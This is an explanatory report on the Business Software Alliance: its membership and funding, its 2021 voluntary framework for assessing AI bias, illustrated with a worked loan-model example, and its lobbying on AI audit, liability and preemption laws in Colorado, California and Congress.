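# BSA (the Business Software Alliance): its AI risk framework and its lobbying on AI law

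## What is BSA and whom does it represent?

The Business Software Alliance (BSA) is a trade association in Washington, funded by enterprise software companies to represent their shared interests to governments. Enterprise software is what businesses and public bodies buy to run payrolls, store files, keep track of customers and protect their networks. BSA had 44 members in July 2026, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, Salesforce and SAP. It began in 1988 as an alliance against illegal software copying, and piracy settlements still brought in about a third of its income in the year to September 2024. In 2021 BSA published a method for companies to find and reduce bias in their AI systems, and since then it has lobbied on AI law in Congress, the US states and the European Union.

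### From piracy to AI

In November 1987, seven American computer companies gave the Hong Kong customs service information about nine piracy syndicates. More than 60 inspectors raided nine sites and arrested ten people, according to the companies' announcement, *Seven U.S. Companies Take Action to Fight Software Copyright Infringement* (1987). The next year, five of the seven (Ashton-Tate, Autodesk, Lotus, Microsoft and WordPerfect) joined with Aldus to form a permanent group. The Boston Globe's *Business Firms Unite* (1988) reported the news on October 14, calling the group the "Business Software Association". It had an office in Washington and a lawyer, Douglas E. Phillips, as its president. Besides fighting piracy abroad, the group wanted stronger protection of intellectual property and lower trade barriers, which required lobbying governments from the start.

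BSA was founded in 1988. A newspaper reported the founding that month, and 1988 is also the year given in BSA's *Form 990*, the yearly return that American non-profits file with the tax authorities. In a later announcement, BSA (2012) counted 24 years since its beginnings, which gives the same date. Some reference works and a BSA press release of January 2025 give 1998, which is probably a typing error.

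BSA relied on tip-offs to find companies that used software without a licence. By the late 1990s it ran more than 50 telephone hotlines around the world for reporting them, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Protect Your Business From Liability for Software Piracy*, and it pursued the credible tips on its members' behalf. It still does this, and its tax return for the year from October 2023 to September 2024 lists about 14,500 leads from the public and about 3,200 enforcement actions against companies. That year, $10.2 million of its $29.3 million in revenue came from settlements and $16.2 million from membership dues. Three of BSA's five best-paid contractors, in Greece, Thailand and Spain, did enforcement work.

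On October 11, 2012, the Business Software Alliance renamed itself "BSA | The Software Alliance", and BSA (2012) presented the new brand as a sign that the group was stepping up the fight against piracy. It returned to its old name on January 6, 2025, after a board decision in late 2024. Victoria Espinel, the chief executive, explained in BSA (2025) that the old name "helps to clarify our work" for the enterprise software industry. The worry about confusion seems real, since BSA had already reminded a US agency in 2022 that AI is about more than robots, self-driving vehicles and social media, and that businesses of every size use it in their ordinary operations.

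Espinel has led BSA since 2013. She previously coordinated intellectual property enforcement at the White House, experience that suited BSA well at the time. Under her, BSA's agenda widened to include privacy, cybersecurity, digital trade and AI. She testified on machine learning before the Senate Commerce Committee in December 2017, then oversaw the year-long project with member companies that produced BSA's 2021 AI risk framework. In September 2023 she returned to the committee to ask for a law on AI.

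### The members

BSA lists its members in footnotes to its letters to governments, so the membership can be tracked over time. *Comments on NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (BSA, 2022), sent to the US standards agency NIST, listed 37 companies. *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Espinel, 2023), her Senate testimony, listed 39. A July 2026 letter to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee, on what BSA wants from AI legislation, listed 44 (BSA, 2026).

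| Date of list | Members | New since the previous list | Gone since the previous list |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 37 | | |
| September 2023 | 39 | Elastic, Juniper Networks, Palo Alto Networks, Rubrik | CrowdStrike, Intel |
| July 2026 | 44 | Amadeus, Asana, Avalara, Cohere, Cohesity, Dassault Systèmes, Datadog, EY, HubSpot, Notion, OpenAI, PagerDuty, Veeam | CNC/Mastercam, Informatica, Juniper Networks, Prokon, Splunk, Trimble, Twilio, Unity |

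(The count treats TrendAI, on the 2026 list, as the successor to Trend Micro on the earlier ones.)

Twenty-eight companies appear on all three lists, including Adobe, Cisco, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, Salesforce, SAP, ServiceNow and Workday. Of the six founders, only Autodesk and Microsoft remain under their own names. The departures can overstate how much the membership has changed, because some companies left the list when other members bought them. Cisco bought Splunk, and Salesforce bought Informatica.

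The new members matter more for AI policy because OpenAI and Cohere make general-purpose AI models, which can serve many tasks and be built into other companies' products. No company on the 2022 list had that as its main business, though several, including Microsoft and IBM, worked on such models. OpenAI had joined by January 2026, when MLex's *Business Software Alliance calls for US AI law 'preemption with precision'* (2026) named it alongside Microsoft. BSA now has to find positions that suit both the makers of large models and the many members whose products can run on another company's model.

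Google, Amazon, Meta, Anthropic and Nvidia are among the largest AI companies, and none of them is on the 2026 list, so BSA cannot be taken to represent "the AI industry", or even the companies that build the most capable models. The kind of company BSA represents does not explain the absence of Google and Amazon, which sell a great deal of software and computing to businesses. Apple is also not on the list, although an older BSA filing to the US antitrust authorities names it as a member, along with Dell and Intuit.

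BSA's members do not all pay the same dues. Germany requires lobby groups to name their large contributors, and BSA's entry in the lobby register of the German Bundestag (2022), last updated in March 2026, lists Microsoft as the only company that paid more than a tenth of the dues. The entry puts total dues for the year to September 2025 at about €24.1 million, so Microsoft paid more than €2.4 million. The total may also include settlements, since it is far above the previous year's $16.2 million. Critics have long charged that BSA acts for Microsoft, and Microsoft's large share of the dues is consistent with that charge but does not prove it.

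### Sellers and users of AI

Most of what BSA wants from AI law follows from how its members make money. A member typically builds one system and sells access to thousands of organisations, which use it on their employees, customers or applicants.

The company that designs, trains or produces an AI system is its developer, and an organization that uses the system is a deployer. If five thousand employers subscribe to a system that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, each employer that uses it is a deployer. So is a public body that uses it, or a bank that scores loan applicants with a similar tool. Often a third company, an integrator, builds the developer's model into its own product. One company can hold all these roles. For example, a seller of hiring software that screens its own applicants with it is both developer and deployer.

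Ranking applicants is a standard example of high-risk AI, which means AI used where errors can seriously harm people, as in decisions on jobs, credit, housing or healthcare. Each law defines the category differently. Espinel spoke of uses that could affect civil rights or "access to important life opportunities". Much of what BSA's members sell falls well outside that. Her examples included a pharmacy chain that forecasts demand for medicines across thousands of stores and a car maker that used AI to redesign a seat bracket, making it 40% lighter and 20% stronger. In its 2026 letter, BSA gave budget forecasting as a low-risk use and contrasted it with running critical infrastructure or deciding who is eligible for something important. BSA has good reason to want a narrow definition of high-risk AI, because the definition determines how many products a law covers.

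For high-risk uses of AI, BSA's preferred tool is the impact assessment, which companies usually carry out themselves. According to Espinel, the assessment should identify a system's possible risks, estimate how much harm they could do and record what the company did to reduce them. She asked Congress to require developers and deployers to complete one every year for these uses, maintain a risk management program and state publicly that they had met both requirements.

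In the hiring case, the two assessments would differ. The developer can examine the past applications it used to train the system and test whether the system ranks equally qualified women or older people lower. But it may not know that one customer uses the tool to pick warehouse staff and another to pick surgeons. The employer knows which jobs it is filling and whether a person reads the lowest-ranked applications, but it probably cannot see the training data.

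In 2022, when NIST was drafting a voluntary guide to managing AI risks, BSA objected that the draft seemed to assume an organisation could see and control an AI system throughout its life. The draft called for examining material that perhaps only the company that trained the model would have. It offered little guidance to companies that had bought their AI from a vendor, or to vendors of general-purpose systems, who might see little of what their customers did with them. BSA generally argues for what it calls role-based responsibility, which means that each company's legal duties should match what it knows and controls.

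In the example, if a law made the developer responsible for every use, one vendor would carry the risk of five thousand employers, including those that had retrained the system or used it for a purpose the vendor never intended. If the employers were responsible for everything instead, they would have to vouch for a system they could not inspect, and some would stop buying it. Either law would hurt BSA's members, who sell such systems. The risk of losing sales also helps explain why BSA asks for some regulation. Espinel told the Senate that businesses will adopt only AI they trust, so a law that reassures customers is good for sales.

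Role-based responsibility is sound as an argument about information, since it makes little sense to demand records from a company that never had them. But the seller partly decides what each side knows and controls. It chooses what documentation to hand over, what the default settings are and how far a customer can test the product before signing. In 2022 BSA proposed that NIST's guide describe deployers as "responsible for contextual decisions relating to how [AI systems] are used". A hospital or a large bank might manage that responsibility well. A firm with thirty employees that switches on the ranking feature in its personnel software is in a weaker position, and the applicant it turns down is in a weaker one still. How well role-based responsibility works therefore depends a good deal on what the developer must tell the deployer, and on who can check it.

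### Money and staff

BSA spent $2.54 million on lobbying in the year to September 2024, about 8% of its expenses, according to its *Form 990*. The return lists 56 employees and pay of $2.38 million for Espinel.

BSA's return lists the lobbying figure among payments to outsiders, so it is unclear how much of the salaries of BSA's own policy staff the figure includes, if any. The return lists another $1.7 million separately as "policy" expenses. The lobbying figure is also a single total for every subject on which BSA lobbies, so it doesn't show how much BSA spent on AI.

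US law also requires quarterly reports on federal lobbying. BSA files these, including the *Lobbying Report* (2026), and outside firms it hires, such as Crossroads Strategies, register separately. People have to register only if they make at least two contacts with officials and spend at least a fifth of their working time for the client on lobbying, so advisers who fall short of either threshold do not appear. State lobbying is listed in other records. CalMatters' *Business Software Alliance*, which tracks testimony in California's legislature, shows BSA's representatives at several hearings in June 2026. VPAP's *Business Software Alliance* lists two lobbyists from the law firm McGuireWoods whom BSA retained in Virginia in January 2025.

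In Germany, BSA declared lobbying spending of between €130,001 and €140,000 for the year to September 2025, and 1.5 full-time equivalent staff. Its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register lists the EU AI Act as a subject, but lobbying of the EU institutions belongs in the separate EU Transparency Register, as that register's *Guidelines* describe. BSA's US tax return gives some indication of its spending in Brussels, showing that one contractor there, TB Technology, received $458,232 for policy work in the year to September 2024.

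These figures exclude what BSA's members spend on their own lobbying, which can be far more. Microsoft declared €7 million to €8 million for lobbying the EU in the year to June 2024, according to LobbyFacts' *Microsoft Corporation* (2024). OpenAI spent nearly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*, and Anthropic, which is not a BSA member, spent $3.1 million. Members' budgets can't simply be added to BSA's, because a company that lobbies for itself may ask for things that BSA does not.

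## What does BSA's 2021 framework ask of companies, and how did it become a proposal for law?

BSA's requests on AI law go back to *Confronting Bias*, a document of about 30 pages that it published in June 2021. The document sets out a voluntary method for impact assessments and deals only with bias. BSA uses "AI bias" to describe systems that "systematically and unjustifiably" give worse or harmful results to people in particular demographic groups. The word "unjustifiably" means that unequal results don't always count as bias. For example, a bank that turns down people with low incomes will probably turn down more women than men, but this need not be bias, because income affects whether someone can repay a loan.

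### Eight types of bias

BSA sorts bias by the stage at which it enters a system.

| Type | Stage | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | Design | The system predicts the wrong thing, or rests on a prejudiced assumption |
| Historical | Design | The training data reflect past discrimination |
| Sampling | Design | The training data contain too many or too few people from some groups |
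| Labeling | Design | The people who label the training data bring in their own prejudices |
| Proxy | Development | An input stands in for race, gender or another sensitive trait |
| Aggregation | Development | One model for everybody fits the largest group and misses how others differ |
| Deployment | Deployment | The people or conditions in real use differ from the training data |
| Misuse | Deployment | A customer uses the system for something its developer never intended |

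One of BSA's examples is a system that many hospitals used to identify patients who needed urgent care. It was trained on past healthcare costs, which were easier to obtain than data on how ill people were. Minority patients had had less access to care, so less had been spent on them, and the system put healthier white patients ahead of them. BSA lists the case under problem formulation because the system may have predicted costs well, but cost was the wrong measure of need.

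A more mundane example of sampling bias comes from Boston, which tried to find potholes with a smartphone app. The reports came disproportionately from affluent neighbourhoods, where more people could afford smartphones and data plans. A repair schedule based on those reports would have favoured those neighbourhoods.

### One loan model, step by step

BSA asks companies to set up a governance structure with written policies, named staff and a route for taking problems to senior management. It also asks them to carry out impact assessments, which it breaks down into more than 50 short instructions. A system that could materially harm people needs a full assessment, but a tool that recognises fonts may not.

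Suppose a software company is building a model to score loan applicants, and a bank plans to use it. At the design stage, the company writes down what the model should predict (say, whether a borrower repays within three years), who will use it, whom it could affect and how somebody might misuse it. It also chooses a fairness measure before there is a model to test, and records why it chose that one. For example, it might decide that a person's chance of approval should depend on whether they would repay, not on which group they belong to. If it leaves a risk of bias unaddressed, it has to record why it finds the risk acceptable.

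For a high-risk system, these records go to the company's senior leadership, who make the "go/no-go" decision. BSA puts this step at the beginning, before anyone has gathered data or trained a model. Before release, the developer must check that it has reduced the risks enough to satisfy its own policies, but BSA lists no second go/no-go decision at that point.

The developer next records where the data came from, compares the people in them with the population the bank serves, and looks for traces of past discrimination. Loan records show repayment only for people who got a loan. If loan officers used to turn away good applicants from one group, the records contain no repayments from those applicants. BSA suggests collecting more data or generating synthetic examples of an under-represented group, but the synthetic examples are based on people already in the data, so they would reveal little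 about those who are missing.

During development, the company chooses the model's inputs. BSA warns that leaving out race and gender is not enough, because other inputs can stand in for them. It wants companies to use an input that correlates with a sensitive trait only if it has "a strong logical relationship" to what the model predicts. Income and shoe size both correlate with gender, but only income passes this test.

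Most real inputs are harder to judge than shoe size. BSA mentions research suggesting that whether a person owns a Mac or a PC may help predict whether they repay a loan, but it warns against using this because Mac ownership correlates closely with race. Predictive power alone therefore does not justify an input. Under BSA's method, the developer also has to decide whether the connection is logical.

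Suppose the developer then tests the model on records of 1,000 past borrowers from group A and 1,000 from group B to see which of them the model would have approved. These numbers are also invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who repaid | 800 | 500 |
| Of these, approved by the model | 720 (90%) | 450 (90%) |
| Borrowers who defaulted | 200 | 500 |
| Of these, approved by the model | 40 (20%) | 100 (20%) |
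| All approvals | 760 (76%) | 550 (55%) |

By the measure that the developer chose, the model is fair. Good borrowers have a 90% chance of approval in either group, and bad ones a 20% chance. But the model approves 76% of group A and only 55% of group B, so it fails a different measure, equal approval rates. The approval rate in each group is 0.9 times the share who repaid plus 0.2 times the share who defaulted:

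- Group A: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76
- Group B: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55

The model can't satisfy both measures as long as the two groups repay at different rates and it approves good borrowers more often than bad ones. To lift group B to 76%, it would have to approve 210 more people. Only 50 of the people it rejected in that group had repaid, so at least 160 of the extra loans would go to people who defaulted. Cutting group A to 55% would mean turning down at least 170 people who repaid.

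If the developer finds the result unacceptable, BSA suggests changing the training data, training the model to optimise for fairness as well as accuracy, or adjusting the model's scores. It says people who did not work on the model should then review the tests. All this assumes that the developer knows who belongs to which group. BSA acknowledges that the developer may not know, or that the law may forbid guessing, and in that case suggests relying on the judgement of experts in the field.

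By the time the bank starts using the model, the companies need to have settled who is accountable for its decisions, how they will notice that new applicants differ from the training data, and whether they can safely switch the model off. The developer supplies documentation and can prohibit some uses in the licence. The bank trains its staff. Applicants should be able to report concerns and, because a loan decision is consequential, to appeal it.

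### Who does the work

How much of this falls on the bank depends on the kind of model it buys. If every customer gets the same finished model, which BSA calls static, the developer carries most of the responsibility. If the bank can retrain a customizable model on its own loan records, the two companies share the responsibility. If the developer trains a bespoke model for the bank on the bank's data, they also share it, but the bank carries most of it.

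The rule for bespoke models is the hardest to defend, because a small credit union that hands over its records and gets a model back would bear most of the responsibility for a model it could not have built. BSA does say that nobody can assign these duties in the abstract, and offers the three kinds of model as illustrations.

BSA asked NIST for the same flexibility in *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), its comments on the agency's first draft. It wanted NIST to recognise that the division of work depends on how far the customer adapts the model, and to avoid "drawing any bright lines" about who does what. A small buyer might find a clear rule more useful.

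### Who checks the company

BSA has a good reason for letting companies choose a fairness measure. It cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who counted at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, and BSA notes that no system can satisfy all of them at once. In the loan model, the problem arises with just two. But this doesn't show that the company should be the one to choose, since a legislature or a bank regulator could pick a measure for lending. BSA accepts that the choice must fit any existing legal requirements. Making the developer choose before testing guards against picking a measure because the model passes it, but the record of that choice stays inside the company, so outsiders can't tell whether it was made before the testing.

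BSA also warns that reducing bias against one group can increase it against another or make a system less accurate. That is true of the loan model if the repayment records are a fair guide to who deserves credit, but such records can be biased. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) examines COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending, and finds that common AI models worsen the racial bias already in the data. Fairness constraints could improve decisions there. When records are biased, a model corrected for bias may appear less accurate partly because it repeats fewer of the past mistakes in those records.

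The reviewers can all be employees, though BSA wants them to be separate from the development team. It recommends consulting outsiders where a company's staff lack diversity or expertise, but it does not require an outside check. BSA defended this position to NIST in April 2022, asking the agency to make clear that "auditors" could be a company's own personnel. In its comments on the second draft, it asked for "external stakeholders" to include other in-house staff. Companies also don't have to publish anything, though developers "may wish" to tell the public how they handle bias.

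In a January letter to the White House science office, BSA (2022) argued that technical standards for AI were still immature, so assessments by the companies that build and use the systems were the most effective tool available. The standards were immature then, but that justifies self-assessment only as a stopgap, and BSA still objected to parts of NIST's advice on independent audits in May 2024. This dispute recurs throughout its later lobbying. In the same letter, BSA also asked the government to make sure that civil rights agencies had the powers and money to enforce discrimination law where AI is used.

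A larger weakness is that BSA sets no standard that a model must meet before release. A developer can follow every instruction, find that its model treats one group badly, record why it considers that acceptable, and release the model anyway.

### Has it worked?

There appears to be no published case of a company using BSA's framework to find or reduce bias. BSA's *Confronting AI Bias* (2021) describes the launch event in June 2021, where executives from Adobe, Salesforce and Workday talked about their companies' own methods. Workday later called NIST's framework its "concrete benchmark" for AI governance. BSA drew on the experience of leading AI developers when it wrote the framework, so some members may well do much of what it recommends under another name, but outsiders can't tell how much.

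There is also little evidence on AI impact assessments in general. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, compared 16 risk assessment frameworks, including Microsoft's but not BSA's, and noted that it was unclear how well such frameworks assess or reduce risks.

Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, tried three impact assessment templates on 38 students, who worked in small teams on an imaginary video chatbot. For half the teams, the chatbot interviewed job applicants. Afterwards, half the students had changed their minds about which value was most urgent to protect, and average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. Students also tended to pick up the concerns their template mentioned. Five students who used Microsoft's template added stereotyping to their top concerns,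 while none who used the other templates did.

This suggests that a detailed list of biases can get people to look for them, which is encouraging for BSA's approach. But the evidence comes from a single 80-minute class, the researchers ran no significance tests, and they had no real system whose bias they could measure before and after.

### From voluntary method to proposed law

When BSA launched the framework, it already supported legislation that would make organisations assess high-risk AI before deploying it. Rich Sauer, Workday's chief legal officer, said at the launch that it would help if customers knew that the law required Workday's precautions and that "there's a regulator looking over their shoulder".

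In October 2021, BSA's Aaron Cooper presented the framework to a House task force on AI. According to the hearing record, the House Committee on Financial Services' *Beyond I, Robot* (2022), he argued that anything illegal for a person to do should stay illegal when an AI system does it. Asked about software that screens out job applicants, he called for a documented impact assessment and steps to reduce the risk. Records kept during the process would also help a company trace a failure to its cause. Representative Ayanna Pressley wanted "frequent and independent audits", which BSA's framework does not require.

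NIST published its own voluntary framework in early 2023. It covers many risks besides bias and groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. BSA's *Managing AI Risks* (2023) compared the two frameworks and found that they overlapped on most of the main points, including fairness tests, assigned responsibilities and plans for incidents, though BSA's went into more detail on bias and data. With NIST's framework published, BSA could point Congress to a government document instead of an industry one.

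Espinel called for legislation in her Senate testimony of September 12, 2023. She said documents like BSA's had moved the debate forward, but "they are not enough, and legislation is needed". She asked for the three duties mentioned earlier (a risk management program, yearly impact assessments and public certification of both), and said companies could use NIST's framework to set up the program. She also pointed out that NIST's cybersecurity framework began as a voluntary tool and became mandatory for federal agencies in 2017.

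The law would cover AI systems that determine whether a person is eligible for:

- housing
- employment
- credit
- education
- healthcare
- insurance
- access to physical places of public accommodation, such as hotels and restaurants

That is narrower than BSA's earlier advice to companies. In 2021 it wanted companies to assess any system that might materially affect the public. In its April 2022 comments, it suggested that NIST prioritise systems that could cause serious physical or psychological injury or threaten human rights. Neither test appears in Espinel's list. Policing is also missing, although one of the cases in *Confronting Bias* is a system said to recognise criminals by their faces. A narrower scope is easier to defend for a legal duty than for voluntary advice, though it also suits BSA's members.

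The hypothetical loan model would fall under the law because it decides who gets credit. The developer and the bank would each have to assess it every year and certify publicly that they had done so. A rejected applicant from group B could find out that the assessments existed, but not that the model approved 55% of one group and 76% of the other. In her written testimony, Espinel did not ask for the results to be made public, and she proposed no outside auditor, fairness threshold or penalty.

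It was still a request for binding rules, which trade associations rarely make. It is less clear how much the rules would have cost BSA's members. BBB National Programs' *Spilling the Tea on AI Accountability*, a review of comments to another US agency, found that industry groups usually prefer voluntary tools but predicted "little to no pushback" against mandatory impact assessments, partly because state privacy laws already required similar ones. Nine days after Espinel testified, three Democrats introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have required impact assessments. BSA (2023) called that "the right overall approach" but said it was concerned about how workable the bill would be.

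## Which AI laws has BSA backed and opposed in the United States?

Congress did not pass the law that Espinel asked for in 2023, and the states began writing their own. BSA tells state legislators that it would prefer a single national law, but it still works on their bills. BSA's list of its AI filings includes letters or testimony to legislators in nine states besides California and Colorado, among them Texas, Virginia and New York. BSA has generally accepted that companies need legal duties for high-risk AI and argued about what those duties should be.

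### Connecticut and Colorado

Connecticut state senator James Maroney set up a working group to shape an AI bill. Its members included BSA, Amazon Web Services, a former IBM executive, academics and lawyers, according to *BSA’s Meghan Pensyl on AI Legislation in CT and CO* (Culhane, 2024). The bill called for impact assessments of high-risk AI. It passed the state Senate in 2024, but Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto and the House never voted on it.

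Colorado passed a similar bill that May. Its AI Act required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI. They also had to run risk management programs, conduct impact assessments and notify consumers and the state attorney general, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law* (2026). Espinel had asked Congress for much of this.

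BSA's Meghan Pensyl said the Colorado bill needed "a bit more work". She objected mainly to a duty to tell the attorney general when a system had caused discrimination or was likely to. Consumer advocates thought the law too weak. In a letter that December, the Consumer Federation of America (2024) asked the state to strengthen the assessments, close loopholes and let consumers sue.

The 2024 law never took effect. Legislators delayed it until June 2026 while they looked for a replacement, and they struggled most over who should be responsible for a discriminatory decision. Brianna Titone, one of the law's sponsors, wanted developers to share liability with the businesses that used their tools. Without that, she said, a notice does little for a person who loses a job or an insurance policy and has "no recourse." Bloomberg Government's *State Efforts to Regulate AI Hiring Pivot After Trump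 Pushback* (2025) reported her argument and the technology industry's resistance to it.

The 2026 replacement, SB26-189, removed the duty of care, the risk management programs for deployers and the annual impact assessments, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Companies must instead tell people when AI materially influences an important decision, explain bad outcomes, and give them a way to correct data and get human review.

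In BSA's May 5 letter, *Significant Concerns with Liability Regime and Definitions in SB 189* (2026), Pensyl welcomed the end of disclosures to the attorney general but objected that the bill could make developers liable under the state's discrimination law for decisions they "have no insight into or control over". BSA preferred to assign responsibility by role, so that each company would be liable only for failing at its own duties.

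That is fair to a developer whose customer has retrained the tool, but much less fair when the bias is in a finished model that every customer gets. In that case, BSA's own 2021 framework puts most of the responsibility on the developer.

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on May 14 with the shared liability rules still in it, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. BSA lost on liability but got rid of the reporting duty it had disliked since 2024. The bill also dropped the impact assessments BSA had long recommended, which its letter had not asked legislators to keep. In July, BSA sent the attorney general comments on how to implement the law.

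### Self-assessment or independent audits

The longest-running dispute over these bills is about who examines the AI system. In early 2024, bills in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington closely resembled parts of a model bill from Workday, a BSA member. The Record obtained a draft of the model bill for its article *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*. The draft relied on impact assessments and did not include independent audits. Workday said it had not lobbied on the subject in Illinois or Rhode Island. The article does not mention BSA or suggest that Workday was acting for anyone else.

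Critics focused on a phrase that limited the rules to tools built or modified to be the "controlling factor" in a decision. If software ranked 1,000 applicants and a recruiter read only the top 50 applications, the employer could say that the recruiter controlled the decision, so the law did not apply. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told The Record that this loophole "swallows the entire law". Without an outside audit, it would be hard to prove the employer wrong. Workday answered that the law should distinguish such cases from those where no informed human is in charge, and called impact assessments a "tried and tested tool".

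California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's 2024 bill relied on impact assessments, and executives from Workday and Microsoft praised it in her press release. In 2025 she introduced AB 1018, which required independent audits, and BSA led a campaign against it.

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis (2025), AB 1018 would require a developer to evaluate its system before release and every year afterwards, and to hire an independent auditor to check its compliance with the law. A deployer whose system affected more than 6,000 people in three years would need an outside auditor to carry out an impact assessment. Summaries of the auditors' findings would be public. People would get notice that a system was in use, a chance to opt out in most cases, and a right to appeal. In its letter of August 11, BSA proposes replacements for several of these duties.

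| | AB 1018 (July 2025) | BSA's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those that materially affect the cost, terms, quality or accessibility of 16 kinds of service or opportunity | Those that grant or deny a person one of seven |
| Who checks | Independent auditors | The companies themselves, through impact assessments |
| What developers look for | Intended unequal treatment and likely unequal effects | Unlawful algorithmic discrimination |
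| Who enforces | The attorney general, local prosecutors and two state agencies | The attorney general alone |

The first row makes a large practical difference. AB 1018 would cover a system that raises somebody's insurance premium, because the system affects the cost of insurance. The same system would probably fall outside BSA's definition, because the person still gets the insurance.

BSA (2025) also said developers would have "little to no insights" into unequal effects, since they rarely deal with the people whose data a customer puts through the system. That is true of effects after the sale, but the bill called for developers to state what was reasonably likely to happen, and BSA's own framework recommends testing a model for unequal results before release.

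BSA objects that there are no comprehensive standards for auditing AI, too few auditors and no professional body to certify them, so two auditors might reach different verdicts on the same system. It also objects that an audit can expose trade secrets, personal data and the system itself. The bill partly addressed this by letting companies redact trade secrets and by limiting publication to summaries, but giving an auditor large sets of personal data would still be a real privacy risk.

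The bill's sponsors, TechEquity Action and the union SEIU California, wanted an independent party to verify the tests before anyone used a system on the public. The committee added in its analysis that audits protect careful companies from competitors who skimp on safety and produce evidence for regulators and courts. State agencies often lack the staff and expertise to gather this evidence themselves. The committee also quoted a 2024 federal report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) called independent audits and evaluations "central to any accountability structure".

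NTIA agreed with BSA that much work remained on standards, but it recommended starting audits anyway, with auditors explaining their methods in the meantime so that others could judge them. BSA wants the standards to come first. Waiting would avoid many superficial audits, but companies have less reason to pay for an auditing profession when no law requires audits.

Another Bauer-Kahan bill, AB 1405, would have made auditors who do work required by state law register with a state agency, pay a fee and describe their methods. BSA also opposed this bill. In its letter, BSA (2025) argued that California was bypassing the international bodies that normally write technical standards, and noted that one of those bodies had already published more than 20 AI standards.

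BSA objected to audits because nobody oversaw the auditors, then objected to a bill to oversee them, though a register of auditors does not itself set a standard for audits. BSA called AI standards immature in January 2022 and was still calling them unfinished in August 2026. It has not said at what point it would accept mandatory audits.

AB 1018 stalled in September 2025. Fox-Sowell (2025), in *BSA Releases Statement on AB 1018 Pause*, quoted BSA's complaint about an "untested audit regime". Craig Albright, BSA's head of US government relations, said in the same piece that there was still "a path forward". The bill was before the legislature again by August 2026.

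### California's 2026 bills

That month, appropriations committees in Sacramento advanced four other bills that BSA opposed. Two of them, SB 813 and the revived AB 1405, dealt with auditing and standards. BSA (2026) said in an August 14 statement that these two bills "put the cart before the horse". It opposed AB 1609, on AI in call centres, and SB 947, on AI in employment, because they would add rules that applied only in California.

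*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed bills on independent audits by mid-September. These bills probably include at least one of the two audit bills that BSA had opposed.

SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", bars employers from disciplining or firing someone solely on the output of an automated system. If an employer relies "primarily" on the system, a person must corroborate the result. The employer must then notify the worker and, on request, describe the data used. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill.

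BSA's letter of August 25 is its most detailed objection to any of these bills. BSA (2026) pointed out that California's privacy agency already had rules for decisions that software makes without real human involvement, which employers had to follow from January 2027. SB 947 would take effect only six months later. Civil rights rules on automated employment decisions had been in force since October 2025. If SB 947 and AB 1018 both became law, one firing could fall under four sets of rules with different definitions. Newsom had vetoed a similar bill, SB 7, in 2025, partly because he wanted to see how the existing rules worked first.

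SB 947 overlaps with the privacy agency's rules, but it also covers a case they leave out. If a manager looks at a worker's file and has the power to overrule the software, but follows its recommendation nearly every time, the agency's rules on automated decisions would probably not apply because a human is involved. Some commenters warned during the agency's rulemaking that employers would exploit this gap, but the agency kept the narrower rule. BSA argued that the legislature should respect that choice.

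Legislators removed workers' right to sue from California's No Robo Bosses Act before Governor Newsom signed it at the end of September, and BSA welcomed the change. The act was the country's first ban on firing decisions made by AI alone, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*.

### "Preempt With Precision"

A federal law could preempt, or override, many of these state laws. In 2025 the Senate rejected a proposed ban on state AI laws. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that sought to challenge or preempt such laws.

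BSA made a narrower proposal in January 2026. In *Preemption With Precision* (2026), Albright argued that when Congress sets a national approach to a specific AI issue, it should displace only the state laws on that issue. His example was the safety of frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), which California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already regulate. A federal law on frontier safety would replace both but leave in place Colorado's law on automated decisions and any state limit on firing by software. Albright said states could keep contributing on workplace protections, consumer protection and action against fraud.

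Albright presented this as a way to win votes from both parties, since Congress would have to agree on only one issue at a time. The federal rules would not necessarily be as strict as the state rules they replaced. He suggested that Congress require developers of dangerous frontier models to write safety frameworks and disclose relevant information about them. He also suggested a voluntary disclosure standard that would exempt companies that followed it from state transparency duties.

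BSA repeated the slogan when the White House released its legislative framework on March 20. Espinel praised its sections on fraud, workforce training, access to training data and the testing of AI systems. In BSA's *National AI Legislative Framework Sets Path for Action by Congress* (2026), she said a national law should still allow "appropriate state-level flexibility".

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Albright called it "a credible and substantive effort" and liked its support for research, job training and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its statement, BSA reserved its comments on model definitions, thresholds, audits and reporting, and gave no details of what it wanted changed (BSA, 2026). Those provisions determine which companies the law would bind and what they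 would have to do, so BSA praised the draft without accepting its main obligations.

### The July 2026 letter

In its July 10 letter to Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee, BSA wrote that an effective national framework should cover "both AI development and use" and preempt corresponding state obligations.

The word "corresponding" preserves the January principle, but a federal law that covers more subjects will displace more state laws. If it covered AI in employment, it could displace SB 947 and much of Colorado's law. BSA also did not repeat Albright's assurance that states could go on protecting workers and consumers. It wanted to reduce "competing and/or burdensome" state obligations, which could include a strict state law that doesn't conflict with any other law.

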